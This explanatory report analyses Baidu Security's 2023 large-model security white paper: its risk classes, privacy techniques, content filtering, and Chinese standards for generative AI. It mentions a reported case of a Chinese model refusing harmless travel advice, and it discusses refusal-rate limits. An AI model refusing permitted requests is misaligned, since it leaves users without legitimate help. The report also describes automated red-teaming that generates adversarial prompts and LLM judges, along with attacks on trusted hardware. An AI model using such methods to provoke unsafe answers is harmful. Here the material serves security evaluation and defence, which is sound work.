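# Baidu Security's white papers on AI and large-model security

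## What Baidu Security published and how it divides the risks

Baidu Security is the security division of Baidu, the Chinese internet company that began in web search and now makes the ERNIE family of language models (Wenxin in Chinese). In August 2023 the division published the 58-page *大模型安全解决方案白皮书* ("Large Model Security Solution White Paper"). "Large model" (大模型) is the usual Chinese term for a neural network with very many parameters, and here it mostly refers to language models. The white paper sorts the risks of these models into four classes and describes Baidu's own products and methods for addressing each.

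The division had worked on AI for some years by then. According to Synced's *Baidu President Ya-Qin Zhang Talks AI Security* (2018), it had 1,200 employees and had taken "AI Security" as its slogan for 2018. Zhang, who oversaw it, said that Baidu had spent its first decade mainly defending its own systems, and that most of its resources over the previous two years had gone into AI security, including security for its self-driving platform and voice assistant. His example of a vulnerable model was a vision system that mistakes a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign. A chatbot raises other problems because it produces text that the public and the authorities can read, and a good part of the 2023 white paper is about that text.

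### The document and its standing

Version 1.0 is dated 24 August 2023. A copy of the full text is available on a personal website, with the address of Baidu Security's own site at the top of each page. The third of the paper's six chapters describes the risks in twelve pages, and the fourth presents Baidu's remedies in twenty-five. The fifth is about the "blue team" (蓝军), the Chinese name for testers who play the attacker, known in English as a red team. The other three chapters are a preface, an explanation of why the subject matters and a brief outlook. Seven of the ten entries in the bibliography are research papers on computing with private data, so the outside research Baidu cites is almost all about one of its four classes of risk.

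Baidu addresses the white paper to everyone with a stake in large models, and near the end names practitioners, companies and users. The solutions chapter suits a narrower group, companies that build or run a model and might buy protection for it. The chapter opens by offering a full set of security products and services, and the last page of the white paper has a code to scan for enquiries.

The copyright page limits what such a buyer can rely on. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the document serves only as guidance and reference. Its statements are not a warranty or promise to anyone who contracts for the products, and it is not part of the contract. It will also change from time to time as the products do. But in the body of the paper, Baidu writes that its five lines of defence "ensure" that a model's output is safe and compliant. Such disclaimers are common in vendors' literature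 and don't make the technical advice worse, but a customer who wants one of these assurances has to get it into the contract separately.

### Earlier papers

No AI security white paper that Baidu Security issued under its own name before 2023 has been found. A division of AI risk into security, safety and privacy is sometimes attributed to Baidu and dated between 2018 and 2020, but no Baidu text that sets it out has been found either. The three terms are common enough that different groups could have arrived at the division independently. *On large language models safety, security, and privacy* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey from a university in Chengdu, uses the same three headings for language models, but this is not evidence that they came from Baidu.

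Some documents of the period are easy to mistake for Baidu white papers. Huawei's *AI安全白皮书* ("AI Security White Paper") proposes three layers of defence for AI systems. In *人工智能安全框架（2020 年）* ("AI Security Framework"), 魏, 魏 and colleagues (2020) list Baidu among five organisations that helped write it, but the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, led the work and holds the copyright. The white paper mentioned in Zhang's 2018 interview was a national one on AI standardisation, and Zhang said only that Baidu was taking part.

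*AI 安全白皮书* (黄, 王 and colleagues, 2023) can add to the confusion because it also has the same title as Huawei's paper. It is a paper from the Cloud Security Alliance's Greater China branch, an industry body, and Baidu was one of several contributors. The surviving evidence suggests that Baidu helped write another body's framework before issuing its own.

### The new rules and the launch of ERNIE Bot

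China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023. It issued the final version, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) ("Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services"), on 13 July with the backing of six other government bodies. The rules took effect on 15 August, nine days before the date on Baidu's white paper.

A week after that date, on 31 August, Baidu opened its chatbot ERNIE Bot to the general public with the authorities' approval, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens Ernie Bot to public after regulatory approval* (2023). The company had announced the bot in March, according to Engadget's *Baidu opens up its ERNIE generative AI to the public*, and had since taken applications for trial access. *Chinese tech heavyweights release new AI language models* (Fan, 2023) lists ByteDance, SenseTime, Zhipu AI and several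 others that opened their models on the same day. All of them now had the same duties as Baidu, which made them competitors in chatbots and, at least in principle, a market for security products.

The Interim Measures apply to anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public within China. These are the provisions that bear most directly on the white paper:

- Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values". It forbids output that incites subversion, damages the country's image or promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, along with obscene, violent, and false and harmful material. It also calls for measures against discrimination and protects privacy and personal information.
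- Article 7 requires lawful sources for training data and base models. Personal information needs the person's consent or another legal ground.
- Article 9 gives the provider the responsibility of a producer of online content.
- Article 11 bars providers from collecting unnecessary personal information, from unlawfully keeping inputs that identify a user and from unlawfully passing inputs to others.
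- Article 13 requires a safe, stable and continuous service.
- Article 14 tells a provider that finds unlawful content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model by further training or similar means, and report to the authorities. Against users who break the law through the service, the provider must act with warnings, restrictions or suspension.
- Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing of the algorithm for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people.
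- Article 19 obliges providers to explain the sources, scale, type and labelling rules of their training data to inspectors.

Of these articles, Article 9 may matter most to a chatbot company. A provider that counts as the producer of an answer can hardly blame the user who asked for it. Article 11 was also immediately relevant because it limits what a provider may keep of users' feedback, and Baidu's chairman, Robin Li, said at the launch that such feedback from a vast number of users would help improve the model.

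Article 17 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's July regulation covers assessment and filing, and Article 23 requires a licence only where another law or regulation does. TechNode described the regulation more directly as a licence requirement, and in practice the companies waited for approval before they opened their services.

The white paper cites the Interim Measures early on, with the correct starting date, but bases its security test categories on the April 2023 draft. The testing chapter was probably written before July and never revised. The final version differs from the draft in ways a customer would notice. *平衡与发展*, a law firm's commentary (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023), points out that the final version exempts research and internal use that never reaches the public. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) adds that the regulator removed the draft's fines. Baidu does not explain that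 a bank running a model only for its own staff falls outside the Interim Measures, though such a bank may want much of the same protection.

### The four classes

Data security and privacy covers the information that people and companies provide when they train, fine-tune or query a model (fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset). The aim is to let only those the owner authorizes read it.

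Model transfer and deployment concerns the trained model, which Baidu calls an important asset. The model should stay under its owner's control and work as intended once installed.

Content compliance means keeping a model's inputs and outputs within Chinese law and official content rules. It is the largest class, with ten headings, and the only one for which Baidu names government rules as the basis of its solution.

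Business-operation security protects the running service from abuse, which is often automated. It begins at registration and login, before the user asks the model anything.

Baidu says its solution covers a model's whole life, from training through deployment to operation. Most of the four classes span several of these stages. The table shows where the protections apply and adds the closest duties in the Interim Measures, a comparison Baidu does not make.

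| Class | Where Baidu's protections apply | Nearest duties in the Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Data security and privacy | Pre-training, fine-tuning, answering of queries | Articles 7 and 11: lawful training data, care of users' inputs |
| Model transfer and deployment | Training, transfer, deployment, fine-tuning, updates | None specific to the model file |
| Content compliance | Filtering of training data, fine-tuning, live input and output | Articles 4 and 14: forbidden content, action against it |
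| Business-operation security | Registration, login, questions, feedback on answers | Articles 13 and 14: stable service, action against misuse |

The Interim Measures do not specifically require a provider to protect its model file from theft, so companies address the model class of risks mainly to protect their investment. For the other three classes, they must also satisfy the regulator.

### A leaked identity number

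A single incident can fall under three of Baidu's risk categories. For example, a stranger's prompt might make a public chatbot repeat a real person's identity number from a web page in its training data. Under data, Baidu warns of "model memory", meaning that a model retains some of what it has processed. Under model, "knowledge leakage" means that an attacker studies a deployed model's output to infer its training data and perhaps recover some of the original records. Under content, "personal privacy" covers the leak and misuse of personal data through generative AI.

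None of the three entries fits closely. The memory entry covers a model that someone leaks or shares for others to use. A public chatbot can count as shared use, but the remedies Baidu names there, such as encryption and access control, do little when the model reveals the information by answering a question. The privacy entry is broadly worded, but its examples (Google's Smart Compose feature for e-mail, voice assistants, personalised content) all concern data that a company gathers from its own users, and the person whose number leaked may never have used the chatbot. The knowledge leakage entry comes closest, because it describes both the leak and how it happens, through the model's output. But it appears in a section on protecting the model as an asset, and the person harmed has no share in that asset.

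Baidu spreads the remedies across the classes in the same way. Under data, it offers a service that masks sensitive details in a model's replies. Under model protection, it recommends scanning the training text for sensitive information, such as identity numbers. Under content compliance, it offers a filter that does nearly the same job as the scan, deleting personal information from the training text before training starts. If the stranger sends thousands of such prompts by script, the case also falls under the fourth class, which includes defences against bots and scraping.

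The risk classes look most like product lines. The four groups of risks in the third chapter reappear in the same order as four groups of offerings in the fourth. Where a risk's nature and the offering that addresses it suggest different classes, Baidu follows the offering. Managing training text is a data matter, for example, but Baidu puts it under model protection, beside the measures that guard model files. The classes fit kinds of harm or points of attack less well. If they were kinds of harm, the leak of one person's number would belong to only one class. If they were points of attack, it would belong only to the interface where the prompt comes in, and content compliance would be an odd class to include, since a model can produce biased or false text without any attacker.

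This arrangement can help a large company, where the people who encrypt data, review content and track down fake accounts are often in different departments, because it shows each of them what to buy or build. It is less useful for counting risks or deciding who handles an incident. Baidu acknowledges one overlap by referring readers from the operations section back to the data section for fine-tuning after launch, but it does not connect the three entries on leaked training data.

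The Cyberspace Administration of China's regulation does not divide the work this way. It makes the provider responsible for the output under Article 4, for the number's presence in the training data under Article 7 if neither consent nor another legal ground covered it, and for the clean-up under Article 14. A company that organises its defences by Baidu's four classes still has to decide in advance which department will handle such an incident.

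## Data, model and service security: the risks and the protections offered

Fourteen of the white paper's twenty-five pages on remedies cover data protection. Model protection and protection of the running service get about three pages each.

### The risks

Baidu lists three risks to data. Someone may intercept records in transit, for instance when a bank sends customer files to a cloud service for fine-tuning. The model may memorise some of what it processes and reveal it later. And the company that operates the model may look at what its customers send. Baidu says the operator could work out people's preferences, habits and social contacts, use them for targeted advertising, or pass the data to partners, analytics firms and advertisers.

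The model class has four risks, including the knowledge leakage already described. In reverse engineering, the attacker wants the model as well as its training data. A competitor, for example, might query the model systematically to reconstruct its design or weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). Malicious input means code, commands or file paths that the software around the model might execute. The fourth risk is updates, because a new version can introduce a flaw.

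Baidu sorts abuse of the service by stage. Before the exchange with the model begins, fraudsters register accounts in bulk, try stolen passwords and use bots to collect sign-up benefits. Baidu notes that ChatGPT began banning improperly registered accounts on a large scale in April 2023, and reports some improper accounts among the applicants for ERNIE Bot's trial. During the exchange, attackers flood the interface with junk questions, get around rate limits or copy answers in bulk. Afterwards, they can submit false ratings to distort later training, and further fine-tuning creates the same data risks again.

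Baidu's example of scraping is a Beijing company that sued a long-standing partner over a mathematics model called MathGPT, demanding an apology, deletion of the data and one yuan in compensation. The case doesn't fit the risk very well, because the plaintiff accused a model's developer of scraping data, whereas Baidu describes the risk of outsiders scraping a model's answers.

### Federated training

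Federated training lets several organisations train one model without pooling their records. Baidu offers the "horizontal" kind, in which the participants hold the same sort of data about different people, like two banks with different customers. A typical round has four steps:

1. A central server sends the current model to every participant.
2. Each participant trains it on its own records and its own machines, which Baidu connects through a plug-in.
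3. Each participant sends the resulting weights, or the changes to them, back to the server.
4. The server merges the results and starts the next round.

Baidu does not give its merging rule. The usual one is a weighted average,

$$w = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

where $w_k$ is participant $k$'s value for a given weight, $n_k$ is its number of records and $n$ is the total number of records. If a bank with 300 records arrives at 0.2 and a bank with 100 records arrives at 0.6, the merged value is (300 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.6) / 400 = 0.3. The larger bank pulls the result towards its own value.

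Neither the server nor the other participants see a participant's records, but the server receives what each participant computed from its records and keeps the merged model. These results can reveal information about the data. Baidu lists gradient attacks, which work backwards from the changes made in training, among the ways to reconstruct a model or its training data. In describing this setup, Baidu doesn't mention using encryption or added noise to hide the results from the server.

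Baidu says the method solves the problem of interception in transit, though an interceptor can still get training results, just not the records themselves. Baidu also wants to protect the model from the participants, because the developer has invested heavily in it, but doesn't explain how to do this when participants normally need a copy of the model to train it.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy protects data by adding random noise. In the local version, users add the noise before anything leaves their own devices. A randomised procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ and every possible output $y$,

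$$\frac{\Pr[M(x)=y]}{\Pr[M(x')=y]} \le e^{\varepsilon}$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means strong protection, because someone who sees the output can hardly tell which input produced it. Suppose a program reports a yes-or-no answer truthfully three times out of four and flips it otherwise. It reports "yes" with probability 0.75 if the truth is yes and 0.25 if the truth is no. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so $\varepsilon$ is ln 3, or about 1.1. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, the ratio can be at most about 1.11.

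Baidu's overview of where to add noise comes from *Natural Language Understanding with Privacy-Preserving BERT* (Qu, Kong and colleagues, 2021). BERT is an early Google language model that classifies text well but does not hold conversations. Baidu counts four types, though one is a baseline with no noise. Qu and colleagues also relaxed the definition of differential privacy by replacing $\varepsilon$ with $\eta$ times the distance between the two inputs. This makes words with similar meanings hard to tell apart, while unrelated words may be easier to distinguish. A higher $\eta$ means less noise.

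The table gives accuracy on a test in which the model judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. Guessing would score about 50%. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Where the user adds noise | What the service receives | Accuracy at η = 100 | Accuracy at η = 175 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | The plain text | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| The vector for the whole sequence | One noisy list of numbers | Not reported | About 30 points below the no-noise result |
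| The vector for each token | A noisy list of numbers per token | 53.0% | 59.8% |
| The text itself | Readable text with some tokens replaced | 70.3% | 91.5% |

The second row is not strictly comparable with the two below it, because $\eta$ means something different for a whole sequence. At $\eta$ = 175, replacing tokens in the text seems to do almost no harm, but it gives very little privacy. Qu and colleagues recovered 95% of the original tokens by looking up the nearest match for each noisy vector. At $\eta$ = 100 they recovered 34%, but the text was badly garbled. In their example, "the emotions are raw and will strike a nerve" became "fine abused are primitive it will slaughter us nerve".

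Further training on noisy public text raised the accuracy of the token-vector method at $\eta$ = 100 from 53.0% to 70.4%, but the loss of accuracy was still large.

In Baidu's product, a program on the customer's side adds noise to the text, runs the model's first layer and sends the result to the server. The server computes on the noisy data and returns an answer, and the customer's program then tries to remove the effect of the noise. The operator never receives the clean text, but the amount of noise determines how much of it the operator could reconstruct. Baidu publishes neither its $\varepsilon$ nor any accuracy figures. It recommends the method where speed matters more than precision and says the method protects data "to a certain extent", which is a fair description given these results.

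### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption is one of two techniques that Baidu calls "homomorphic cryptography". The customer encrypts a question and keeps the key. The server runs the model on the encrypted question without being able to read it, and returns an encrypted answer that only the customer can decrypt.

With secure multi-party computation, the customer splits each number into random-looking shares and gives them to different parties. For example, 7 might become 12 and −5, and 3 might become 1 and 2. One party adds 12 and 1, the other adds −5 and 2, and their results, 13 and −3, add up to the correct answer, 10. Neither party sees the original 7 or 3. The parties can add without communicating, but they have to communicate to multiply or compare numbers. A language model does both an enormous number of times, so running one this way requires a lot of communication.

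The papers Baidu cites show that running models under multi-party computation was slow in 2023. In *MPCFormer*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2022) measured 59 seconds for one run of BERT with it, against less than a second without it. Communication took up 79% of the 59 seconds. They replaced the slowest functions with simpler ones and retrained the model to imitate the original. The new model was 5.3 times as fast at similar accuracy on a film-review test, and 2.2 times as fast at 97% of the original's performance on a broader set of language tasks.

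*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports running LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on three large servers. The system took about 200 seconds to produce one token from an eight-token input. Its privacy guarantee holds only if all three servers follow the protocol and at most one is used to spy.

Speeds have improved a lot since then. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation ...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used fully homomorphic encryption to run the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on a 128-token input in 366 seconds on one graphics processor. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processed an input of the same length with the same model in 85 seconds on one processor of a different type and 22 seconds on eight. The *TurboFHE* times cover only reading the prompt, and writing an answer token by token takes additional time.

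Even so, the technique is far from ready for a commercial chatbot. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems and found that the largest model run under conventional cryptographic protection had stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024. They estimate that a model with 70 billion would need between about two minutes and several hours per token, depending on the method, which is three to five orders of magnitude slower than ordinary use. The faster figures also tend to be incomplete. One system takes 23 to 38 seconds per pass on models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, but needs hundreds of gigabytes of key material prepared for each query. Comparisons between systems are rough at best, because Das and colleagues judged only one of the 1,891 possible pairs directly comparable.

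Baidu describes its product as a combination of homomorphic encryption, differential privacy and other techniques, but doesn't say how fast it runs. It acknowledges that researchers were still trying to bring performance close to a usable level. This suggests that a customer in 2023 probably could not have bought a practical encrypted chatbot, though encrypted computing may have suited small models and sensitive tasks that could run slowly.

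### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor, designed to stop the machine's operator from reading its contents. The model works on unencrypted data inside it, so it needs no added noise or slow cryptography. Baidu's product is MesaTEE, which Ding (2019), in *MesaTEE SGX*, presented as a framework for AI and big-data analysis on Intel's SGX technology. By 2023 it also supported newer technology from Intel, AMD and the Chinese chipmaker Hygon that protects a whole virtual machine.

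The customer first asks the machine for remote attestation, a signed report of the hardware and software it is running. If the report matches what the customer expects, the customer sends encrypted data, which the machine decrypts only inside the protected area. MesaTEE also checks the signatures of programs before they start and encrypts data on disk and between machines. The program inside the protected area can read all the decrypted data, but the operator's staff and the rest of its software should have access only to encrypted data.

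Baidu claims that MesaTEE performs about as well as unprotected computing when it uses suitable graphics processors or other accelerators. *Intel TDX: Empowering Baidu AI Cloud for Confidential and Efficient LLM Applications*, a later white paper by Intel and Baidu's cloud division, offers some support. They ran the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on an ordinary virtual machine and on a protected one, and compared how many tokens each generated. They call the effect of the protection "minimal" and acceptable for production, but the text gives no percentage. The test notes list an Intel Xeon processor, 22 virtual processor cores and 352 GB of memory, but no accelerator, although the tests concern a service that combines processors with accelerators. Both companies sell the technology, so an independent measurement would carry more weight.

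In its 2023 white paper, Baidu admits that trusted execution environments (TEEs) are relatively easy targets for side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from traces such as timing or memory access. It advises several layers of defence, regular testing and prompt patching.

Patching does not stop every attack on a trusted execution environment (TEE). In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to servers attached inexpensive equipment to the memory and extracted secret keys from TEEs on Intel and AMD processors. This matters because a cloud operator has physical access to its own servers. It is quite plausible that a TEE can run at near-normal speed, but that does not show whether it would protect against the operator.

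### The sandbox

Baidu's fifth protection is a sandbox, a closed environment where people can use a model and data without taking either away. It has five kinds of isolation:

- Interface isolation shows users a picture of the workspace. They can send commands in but cannot copy data out.
- Environment isolation separates a test area, which contains only masked data, from the area where approved programs run on the full data.
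- Network isolation restricts traffic between components to simple, one-way exchanges, so that an attacker who takes over one of them cannot easily reach the next.
- Execution isolation uses virtual machines to keep customers apart from each other and from the physical hardware.
- Data isolation limits who can use which data, where and how.

In the simplest case, the model's owner runs the sandbox. The owner puts in the model and a training program, the customer uploads data, and the sandbox produces a fine-tuned model. In another case, one company owns both the data and the model but has to hire outside specialists, who can use the sandbox to do the work without seeing the original data.

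Each party can use its own key to encrypt what it uploads. But the sandbox has to decrypt the material to use it, and Baidu does not explain what would stop the administrator of the underlying machine from reading it then. The sandbox protects the model's owner from the customer, and both from outside staff, but it does much less to protect the customer from whoever runs the sandbox.

### Whether the customer still has to trust Baidu

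Baidu lists snooping by the operator as a risk, and it is itself an operator. Its five offerings differ greatly in how well they protect a customer from Baidu.

Only fully homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation can remove the need to trust the operator with the content of a question. With fully homomorphic encryption, the customer must keep the key and be able to trust the software that does the encrypting. With multi-party computation, independent organisations must run the servers, because if Baidu ran all of them it could put the shares back together. A customer using a TEE mainly has to trust the chipmaker and the program the customer has verified, but some trust in the operator is still needed because of the physical attacks. Differential privacy limits what the operator learns but reduces accuracy. Federated training keeps raw records away from the operator during training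 but does not protect questions put to the finished model. A customer using a sandbox on Baidu's machines still relies on Baidu's good conduct.

Hiding prompts from the server also conflicts with content compliance, a problem Baidu does not discuss. The Interim Measures make a provider responsible for what its model produces, and Baidu's filters work by checking the text of prompts and answers. They can't search a prompt for forbidden words in the ordinary way if the server can't read it. A filter inside a TEE could search the text without showing it to staff, so TEEs may be the most realistic option for a Chinese provider.

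A company that wants to keep its data from Baidu may find it simpler to run a model on its own premises, and Baidu offers protections for such installations. Members of the public who use a chatbot don't have this option, and the white paper does not state that ERNIE Bot uses any of the five protections for their conversations.

### Training data and model files

Baidu recommends ten controls for training data. Companies should record where data came from and what it is for, grade it by sensitivity, and require approval before it moves. They should verify users, restrict access, encrypt sensitive material and log what people do with it. The remaining controls are masking, backups and automatic detection of items such as identity and bank card numbers. These are ordinary information security measures, and nearly all would be familiar to a hospital or bank. They are still worth adopting, because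 a company that does not know where its training text came from will struggle to answer an inspector's questions about it.

Baidu recommends eight controls that cover the model's whole life cycle: isolated training, digital signatures to reveal tampering when a file moves, a sandbox for the running model, separate permissions and monitoring for copies on a customer's premises, security reviews of updates, audits, quick repairs, and differential privacy during fine-tuning. Only differential privacy is specific to machine learning. The other seven would protect any valuable software, and they work well against theft of a model file or a bad update. They are weaker against knowledge leakage and reverse engineering, because the attacker can work from the model's answers without touching the file. Limits on the number of questions would slow such an attacker down, but Baidu lists them under operations.

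### Protecting the running service

The six operational controls come from Baidu's existing anti-fraud service. Account security combines several proofs of identity at login with careful handling of sessions. Interface protection limits how often someone can send requests. Human verification uses puzzles, sliders or face recognition to keep out bots. Baidu suggests countering scraping by blocking IP addresses and checking which browser a visitor claims to use. Device checks look for hijacked or suspicious phones and computers. Risk intelligence combines outside security reports with the company's own logs.

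None of these methods is specific to language models, and online shops have long used them, but they matter more when every junk question uses expensive computing time. The scraping defences are basic, because a scraper can change its IP address and misreport its browser. No control specifically addresses false feedback, the risk most particular to a model that learns from its users. Account and device checks can reduce the number of fake raters, but they cannot show whether a real user's rating is honest.

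Some of the controls also add to the first problem on Baidu's list, because face recognition, device identification and behaviour analysis all give the operator more personal information. Article 11 of the Interim Measures forbids providers from collecting more than they need. Baidu does not say how long it would keep this information or who could see it.

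## Content security and automated testing

Baidu lists ten risks under the remaining class, content compliance. The last column of the table sorts them by the kind of wrong involved, a classification added by this report.

| Risk | What Baidu has in mind | Kind of wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy | Use of e-mails, voice recordings or browsing history to generate content | Harm to persons |
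| False and misleading information | Deepfake videos, fake news, forged evidence in court | Harm to persons and offence against state rules |
| Ethnic hatred | Hostile language about ethnic, racial, religious or cultural groups | Harm to persons and offence against state rules |
| Bias and discrimination | Prejudice that a model picks up from its training data | Harm to persons |
| Obscenity | DeepNude, an app that made fake nudes from ordinary photographs | Harm to persons and offence against state rules |
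| Political and military content | Serious errors about state leaders, laws, the political system or political events; sensitive military information | Offence against state rules |
| Terror and violence | An app that drew violent scenes from text descriptions | Harm to persons and offence against state rules |
| Copyright | Output that closely resembles existing works | Harm to persons (the owners) |
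| Misuse | FraudGPT and WormGPT, chatbots made for crime | Not a matter of content |
| Responsibility and transparency | Nobody clearly answerable for a mistake; decisions that nobody can explain | Not a matter of content |

Chinese rules touch on nearly all of these, but the political entry differs from the others because the offence needs no victim. Baidu blames such errors on contaminated training data and on users who steer the model into making them. It does not say who decides what counts as an error about a state leader.

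The last two entries are out of place in a list of content. A fraudulent e-mail can read like any other, so a filter that checks only the text may miss it. Unclear responsibility is a legal and organisational problem that none of Baidu's content defences addresses.

### The five lines of defence

Baidu arranges its defences in this order:

1. **Filtering of training data.** A classifier built on ERNIE looks for harmful passages in the training text. Baidu trained it on material labelled in its existing content-review business. A list of sensitive words supplements it, because staff can update a list faster than they can retrain a classifier.
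2. **Intervention.** The system recognises common "red-line" questions, meaning politically sensitive ones, and returns a controlled answer. Customers can also set rules that send any prompt containing certain words to a standard reply.
3. **Classification and rewriting of prompts.** Another classifier labels each prompt by topic (political, pornographic, illegal and so on) and by intent (malicious, attacking, neutral or normal). Baidu supplies templates for rewriting a risky prompt so that the model is more likely to give a compliant answer.
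4. **Safety fine-tuning.** The developer trains the model further on approved instructions and answers. It can then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers, a second model learns their preferences, and the main model learns to produce answers that score well.
5. **Filtering of output.** A dictionary of high-risk words catches what remains. The system removes the words and rewrites the answer before the user sees it.

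Data filtering and fine-tuning shape the model before launch, while the other defences work on live conversations. Baidu admits that automatic checks produce false alarms and misses, that metaphor and satire are hard to check automatically, and that some cases need a human reviewer.

Baidu publishes neither its word lists nor its red-line answers. Readers can therefore only infer from its description how its system would handle a question about keeping basil alive in winter or one about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989.

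The training filter would keep gardening pages and probably discard many accounts of the 1989 crackdown. At the intervention stage, the basil question matches no entry and passes to the next stage. The Tiananmen question probably matches a red-line entry and gets the prepared answer, in which case the model may not need to write anything.

If the system misses the match, the prompt classifier should label the question political in topic and neutral in intent, and a template may reword it. The fine-tuned model then writes the kind of answer its trainers approved, and the output filter removes any listed words. The basil question goes through the same stages unchanged. Baidu does not mention telling the second user that an answer was prepared or a prompt reworded.

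Models sometimes refuse harmless questions. Pan and Xu (2026) report in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that the Chinese model DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. They suggest that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong may have been the reason.

Baidu warns that overly strict intervention can greatly suppress a model's creativity, while lax intervention lets harmful content through. It offers "relatively cautious" default settings and claims that they balance creativity and safety well, but gives no measurements. Strict intervention may mainly affect answers on sensitive subjects. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, an older commentary, found the leading Chinese models close behind ChatGPT on questions that did not trigger censorship.

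### The blue team

Baidu's blue team attacks a model before and after launch to find unsafe answers, which the developers then use to improve the defences. People used to write the test questions and judge the answers by hand. Baidu considers this too expensive, and also too narrow because writers tend to stay within their own experience. It proposes to automate both jobs.

The question generator selects the riskiest examples from public red-team datasets and extracts keywords from current topics in news, social media and forums. It also turns successful questions into templates, which it can combine with the keywords. A language model then produces more questions from small, randomly chosen sets of examples, a technique called stochastic few-shot generation. Baidu wants the questions to be fluent, varied and likely to provoke an unsafe answer. These aims can conflict, because reusing what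 worked before produces many similar questions.

Three methods judge the answers:

- Template matching looks for stock refusals, such as answers that begin with an apology, and marks them as safe.
- A trained classifier predicts the risk of an answer from examples that people have labelled.
- Several large language models read the question and answer together and reason about whether the answer is unsafe.

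Baidu reports that the language models sometimes confuse the question with the answer. They also raise many false alarms about answers that take the correct position on a dangerous subject. The system converts each method's result into a yes or no and combines these results by a weighted vote. The customer can change the weights, but Baidu doesn't suggest any values for them.

With equal weights, the majority decides. If each of three judges is right 90% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

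$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972$$

The judges' 97.2% accuracy is a clear improvement on 90%, but if only 2% of answers are unsafe, only about 41% of the answers they flag would be unsafe. Out of 10,000 answers, they would catch about 194 of the 200 unsafe ones and wrongly flag 2.8% of the 9,800 safe ones, or about 274.

The judges' errors are probably not independent. Two language models trained on similar text may both mistake a news report about terrorism for praise of it, and a classifier may react to the same words. Voting cannot correct a mistake that the judges share. In the table, each judge is 90% accurate, and only the number of shared errors varies.

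| Errors the three judges share | Accuracy of the majority | Unsafe answers caught | False alarms | Flagged answers that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 194 | 274 | 41% |
| Half | 94.2% | 188 | 565 | 25% |
| All | 90.0% | 180 | 980 | 16% |

Baidu gives no accuracy figures for its judges, so these are assumptions. But 90% is realistic for one judge, since *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* presents a classifier that tells sanitised Chinese text from other text with 91% accuracy. The results also depend heavily on the questions. If the blue team's questions make 20% of answers unsafe, about 90% of the flags from independent judges are correct. The same judges would be much less useful for monitoring ordinary conversations, where fewer answers are unsafe.

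Baidu promises customers a detailed evaluation report, but its sample targets have placeholders instead of numbers. The test set must contain at least "xx" items, and the system must find "xx" new risky words a day and discover at least "xx" risks. These targets are counts, so even with the numbers filled in, they would not show what share of a model's answers was safe. The white paper contains no test results for ERNIE or any other model.

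### The national requirements

Six months later, on 29 February 2024, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued official numbers in TC260-003, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024). The document sets out how providers should carry out the safety assessment they submit when registering a service under the Interim Measures. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), built on it and took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu is among the drafting organisations of both.

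Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", from inciting subversion to obscenity and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven violate other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The list includes most of Baidu's ten risks in some form, but not unclear responsibility.

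| Item | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | At least 10,000 entries, updated weekly | Same |
| Main test bank | At least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, updated monthly | Same, covering every language and type of output the service offers |
| Safe answers | At least 90% of 1,000 or more sampled questions, in separate checks by people, keywords and classifiers | At least 90%, in checks by people and by technical means |
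| Questions the model should refuse | Bank of at least 500; refuses at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more | Same |
| Questions it should not refuse | Bank of at least 500; refuses at most 5% of a sample of 300 or more | Same |
| Training data | At least 96% acceptable in a hand check of 4,000 items, and 98% in a technical check of a tenth of the data | Same, checked separately for text, images, audio and video |

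The numbers are less strict than they look. In TC260-003, the sizes of the keyword library and test banks are recommendations. The 2025 standard puts the 90% pass rate in its main text but gives the bank sizes and refusal rates in an appendix of reference methods. At that rate, a model can pass with 100 unsafe answers to 1,000 test questions, although the questions are meant to cover risky topics.

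Faulty judges can also make a model look less safe than it is. If 98% of a model's answers are safe, a single automatic judge that is 90% accurate would rate only about 88% of the answers as safe, and the model would fail the technical check. A provider therefore needs to know how accurate its judges are before it can interpret its pass rate.

The limit on refusals matters most for red-line answers. Providers must test the model on questions it should answer about China's political system, beliefs, history and heroes, so it can't refuse everything political. A prepared answer solves this problem because it counts as a response and its content is controlled. Baidu was already selling prepared answers before the limit existed.

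CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* points out that a model can stay below the 5% refusal limit on the official test and still refuse many harmless questions close to sensitive topics.

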